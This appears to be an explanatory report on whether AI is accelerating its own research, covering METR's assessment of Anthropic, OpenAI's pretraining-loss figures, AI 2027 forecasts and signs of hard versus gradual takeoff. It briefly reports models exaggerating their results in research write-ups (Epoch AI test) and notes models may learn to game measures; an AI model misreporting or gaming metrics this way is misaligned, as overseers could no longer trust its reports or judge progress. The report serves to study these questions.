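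Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites two confident early predictions by executives, both about timelines rather than takeoff. Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, but that date passed without such a system. Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027", which was much earlier than most experts expected.

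The charge poorly explains similar warnings from people who don't work for these companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, accepts that companies have a reason to create hype but points out that Hinton and Bengio also think superintelligence could come within five years. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Bengio works at a university and a non-profit. Only four of the white paper's 22 authors list a company that develops AI among their affiliations, though a fifth, Dawn Song, also works for Meta.

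Patel (2026), another outsider, says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. After three months of following the evidence and arguing with people about it, he moved his estimate to 2030 at the latest.

However, outsiders aren't fully independent of the companies, which supply much of the evidence they rely on, including the rise from 1% to 26% at Anthropic. Outsiders can also have their own reasons to sound alarmed, since warnings attract readers and donors.

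There is also pressure towards scepticism. Academics told Field and colleagues that their peers reward it, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Researchers who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a leading laboratory, where they see new models before anyone else. The split between companies and universities could therefore reflect self-interest, selection or better information, and the interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

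People can also disagree in good faith about what the same facts mean. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

A motive to exaggerate matters less when outsiders can check the claim. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace because of AI. METR had investigated this with unusually deep access to the company. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read METR's public report and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already, a stronger claim than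 the company itself had made while trying to attract investors.

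## What does the evidence on AI speeding up AI research show?

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is the strongest outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. It doesn't settle whether takeoff will be hard, because progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate.

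### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The findings come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

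The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The 1.9 result depends on how one analyses the scores. Other methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.9 may be about right.

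All these figures are for well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR isn't sure how closely these figures track general ability. Models also already score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is causing about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers at the company saw "signs of life". Most of the effect therefore seems to come from people working with AI.

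Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's conclusions go further than the public data would justify, so the redacted evidence presumably supported them, but outsiders can't judge how strongly. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

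Two other details affect how far to trust the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August, it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

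Such small differences matter because Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning threshold. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The faster rise in Anthropic's scores may have little to do with AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good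 enough at the time. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

Independent research supports part of this explanation. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it in three, apparently because of reasoning models. The explanation might also account for the lower figure of 1.4, since the earlier industry-wide trend would already include OpenAI's faster pace.

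METR could reply that it already allows for other causes in late 2025, and that its 80% figure is about why progress is still fast now. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that figure. More data could help distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI's scores followed a roughly straight line after 2024, but a steeper one than before. Anthropic's scores should do the same if reasoning training explains its acceleration, but should curve upwards if AI is contributing more and more to research.

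One large jump could also explain some of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and suggested that scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. This explanation fits the data quite well, but it still includes a considerable acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out a jump with no change of pace, which someone could argue for from Anthropic's public models alone.

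The size of the effect surprised many people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### How much faster must researchers be working?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more, and Cotra estimates how much. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If each normally accounts for half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

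Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra experiments, making research 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times as much labour, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

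The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for only a third, the necessary increase would be 8 to 27 times, even before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. If it counted for two thirds, the increase would be about 3 to 5 times.

The staff's estimates are weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

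The amount of code written is an even less reliable measure of how much AI speeds up research. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day as they used to, but said this almost certainly overstated their productivity gain. Infobae reported in October, citing the company's securities filing, that the figure had passed 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter. That doesn't show that Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast, since coding is only part of research.

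### How good is AI at research?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. The figure comes from a chart that sorts the company's work by level of automation, as rated by Anthropic's own models. If those models tend to overrate AI's contribution, the estimate will be too high.

Narayanan doesn't think the chart shows that an intelligence explosion is near. The highest level, which seems to mean that AI completes a task entirely on its own, was still at 0%. Even if it reached 100%, he expects people would still be needed for the hard-to-specify work that connects one task to the next. He also points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release products somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that their users are much better off.

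METR's assessment partly answers this objection, because it measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, not just how much work the company gave to AI. But Narayanan also worries that if every researcher relies on the same few models, their ideas may become more alike, so each person could produce more while the field as a whole discovers less. Benchmarks may not detect this effect.

Two experiments tested AI's research ability more directly, with very different results. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose which experiments to run and drew conclusions from them. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran the experiments, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human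 experts.

This matters for the compute bottleneck because, on these tasks, better judgment was worth as much as 2.3 times the computing power. AI's efficiency had also doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best human attempts in about June 2026 and would be about 37 times as efficient by October 2027. But eight tasks are a small sample, and nobody knows whether the trend will last.

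In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also exaggerated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method.

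Choosing experiments well on a set task may be easier than inventing a method, and Opus 5.5 is also a newer model than Fable 5. Epoch AI tested only one invention, and most human researchers never make an important one either. The test's results still count against the idea that AI was ready to replace a laboratory's best researchers in the autumn of 2026. The exaggerated write-ups are a separate problem, because a laboratory that believed them would overestimate how fast it was progressing.

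An earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reached a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected the results of both projects. Narayanan accepts that AI may soon overcome such weaknesses, so he doesn't base his argument on them.

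### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The sharpest acceleration is in pretraining loss. This is the logarithm of a model's perplexity after the first stage of training, and it falls as the model gets better at predicting text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published figures for OpenAI's models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed them.

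OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. Researchers would normally expect the decline in loss to slow, because each further reduction takes much more computing power than the last.

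*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for the sudden change than the obvious one, that AI has begun to make breakthroughs in pretraining. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before it built a model code-named Spud, which appeared at about the time of the change. Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human ideas and then used computing power that it hadn't been able to exploit before. The discontinuity in the data would then be real, but it would be caused by accumulated ideas and unused hardware rather than a feedback loop.

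Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two measures of what finished models can do, the Epoch index and MCI, do not break from their trends when OpenAI's loss does. METR used MCI for its own tests of public models in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text before they answer.

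Capabilities can also improve while loss stays about the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from success and failure. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this stage, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. So the sevenfold figure mainly reflects a sudden improvement in one part of OpenAI's work, not a sevenfold increase in the pace of AI progress as a whole.

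### Ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to put dates on a fast takeoff. It describes a fictional American company whose AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in August. By November, the AI is far better at AI research than any person, and in December it becomes superintelligent in every field. Each stage speeds up the research that leads to the next, so the company goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about nine months.

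Kokotajlo and his co-authors later came to expect slower progress, then changed their minds again. Around the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. He then moved the date to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than he had expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's forecasts changed only slightly in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

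METR's report led to a much larger change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier pace. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, and taking 80% of that increase gives a figure close to theirs. The fictional company in *AI 2027* doesn't get this much help from AI until the spring of 2027, so Anthropic was about five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the group's most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%.

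The lead depends on METR's estimates being right. If the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, which is the lowest figure METR mentions in its overall judgment, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24 and the lead might disappear. Being ahead on speed also doesn't mean Anthropic has reached the scenario's later stages early, because those require AI that can do research without people, which METR didn't find.

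Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI could replace the best human AI researchers.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
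| The group's full model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker confirmation than it seems because the methods aren't independent. Most of them extend recent data from one company, so an error in METR's assessment or in Anthropic's own figures could affect several at once. The full model gives a later date if its runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in most runs. The group admits it doesn't yet know why its earlier forecasts were wrong.

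Its members now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Like the forecasts in the table, this assumes that companies don't deliberately slow down much.

### Will the acceleration continue?

Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her estimate of how much faster researchers must be working also gives a reason to doubt this. Because good ideas get harder to find, Anthropic needs more and more research labour just to keep up its doubled pace, and it can't hire people quickly enough to supply it. AI has to supply the rest, and progress accelerates only if AI adds labour faster than ideas get harder to find.

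Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what the report means for each part of the loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour produces more research, and the research produces better AI. He thinks the first effect is much stronger than he used to believe, because AI seems to have added a great deal of labour for a fairly modest rise in capability scores.

He changed his mind much less about the second effect, where the compute bottleneck would appear. Progress accelerated even though training compute didn't grow any faster. This counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without more chips, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that limited computing power will hold progress to several times today's pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent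 further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several bottlenecks, and Davidson notes that METR wasn't confident in this finding.

The effect of research on AI also seems slightly stronger than Davidson had thought. He now thinks shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion are both more likely, but he is much more confident about the timelines. He thinks the evidence on an explosion "could still go either way".

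Skills that are hard to score add further uncertainty. *AI Takeoff: Complex Tasks and Pacing*, a November 2026 post by the LessWrong writer ronbodkin, adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgment. The first is telling whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which AI can practise easily because a larger experiment shows whether it was right. The second is telling whether a better score means that the AI is more useful. This is much harder to practise because a model may have learned to game the measure, and finding out can take months of real-world use.

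The model measures both kinds of judgment in standard deviations, which reflect how widely researchers differ. If both improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI surpasses top experts at virtually every task in June 2027. If the second kind improves by only 0.5 and everything else stays the same, this happens in February 2029.

If research judgment follows a bell curve, an improvement of 3 standard deviations would move an average researcher into about the top 1 in 700, while an improvement of 0.5 would move them only into the top third. Nobody has measured this kind of judgment well enough to know which rate is closer to the truth. The choice of rate moves the date by 20 months, and Patel and Wu were essentially disagreeing about it when they argued over whether AI research has good measures of success. Even the later date is only a little over two years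 away, so someone who expects research judgment to improve slowly could still expect enormous changes soon.

### Evidence that would favour each kind of takeoff

Some future observations would be much more informative than another report that progress has doubled.

| What to watch | Would favour a hard takeoff | Would favour a gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores while computing power grows at its usual rate | The curve keeps getting steeper | A straight line at about twice the old pace |
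| The time between generations of models | Each generation arrives sooner than the last | Training and testing still take months |
| The value of extra AI labour | AI needs far fewer large experiments | Research stops accelerating when experiments run short |
| Work that is hard to score | AI invents methods as good as the best human ones | Gains stay in coding, mathematics and similar fields |
| The gap between laboratories | The leader's unreleased models pull far ahead | Rivals keep reaching the same level soon afterwards |
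| The wider economy | Little changes before AI automates its own research | Weaker AI transforms many industries first |

The first row is the easiest to check, but it may not give much warning. Suppose progress in one case stays at twice its pace before October 2025, while in another it starts at that doubled pace and its speed doubles every six months. After three months, the first case has produced half a year of progress at the old pace and the second about 0.6 years. Scores on METR's graph are rising by about 29 points a year, so the two cases would differ by only about 1.5 points. dprkay found slightly larger gaps between what seem to be two versions of the same model. After six months the difference would be almost 7 points and much easier to see, but progress in the second case would already be four times as fast as before October 2025.
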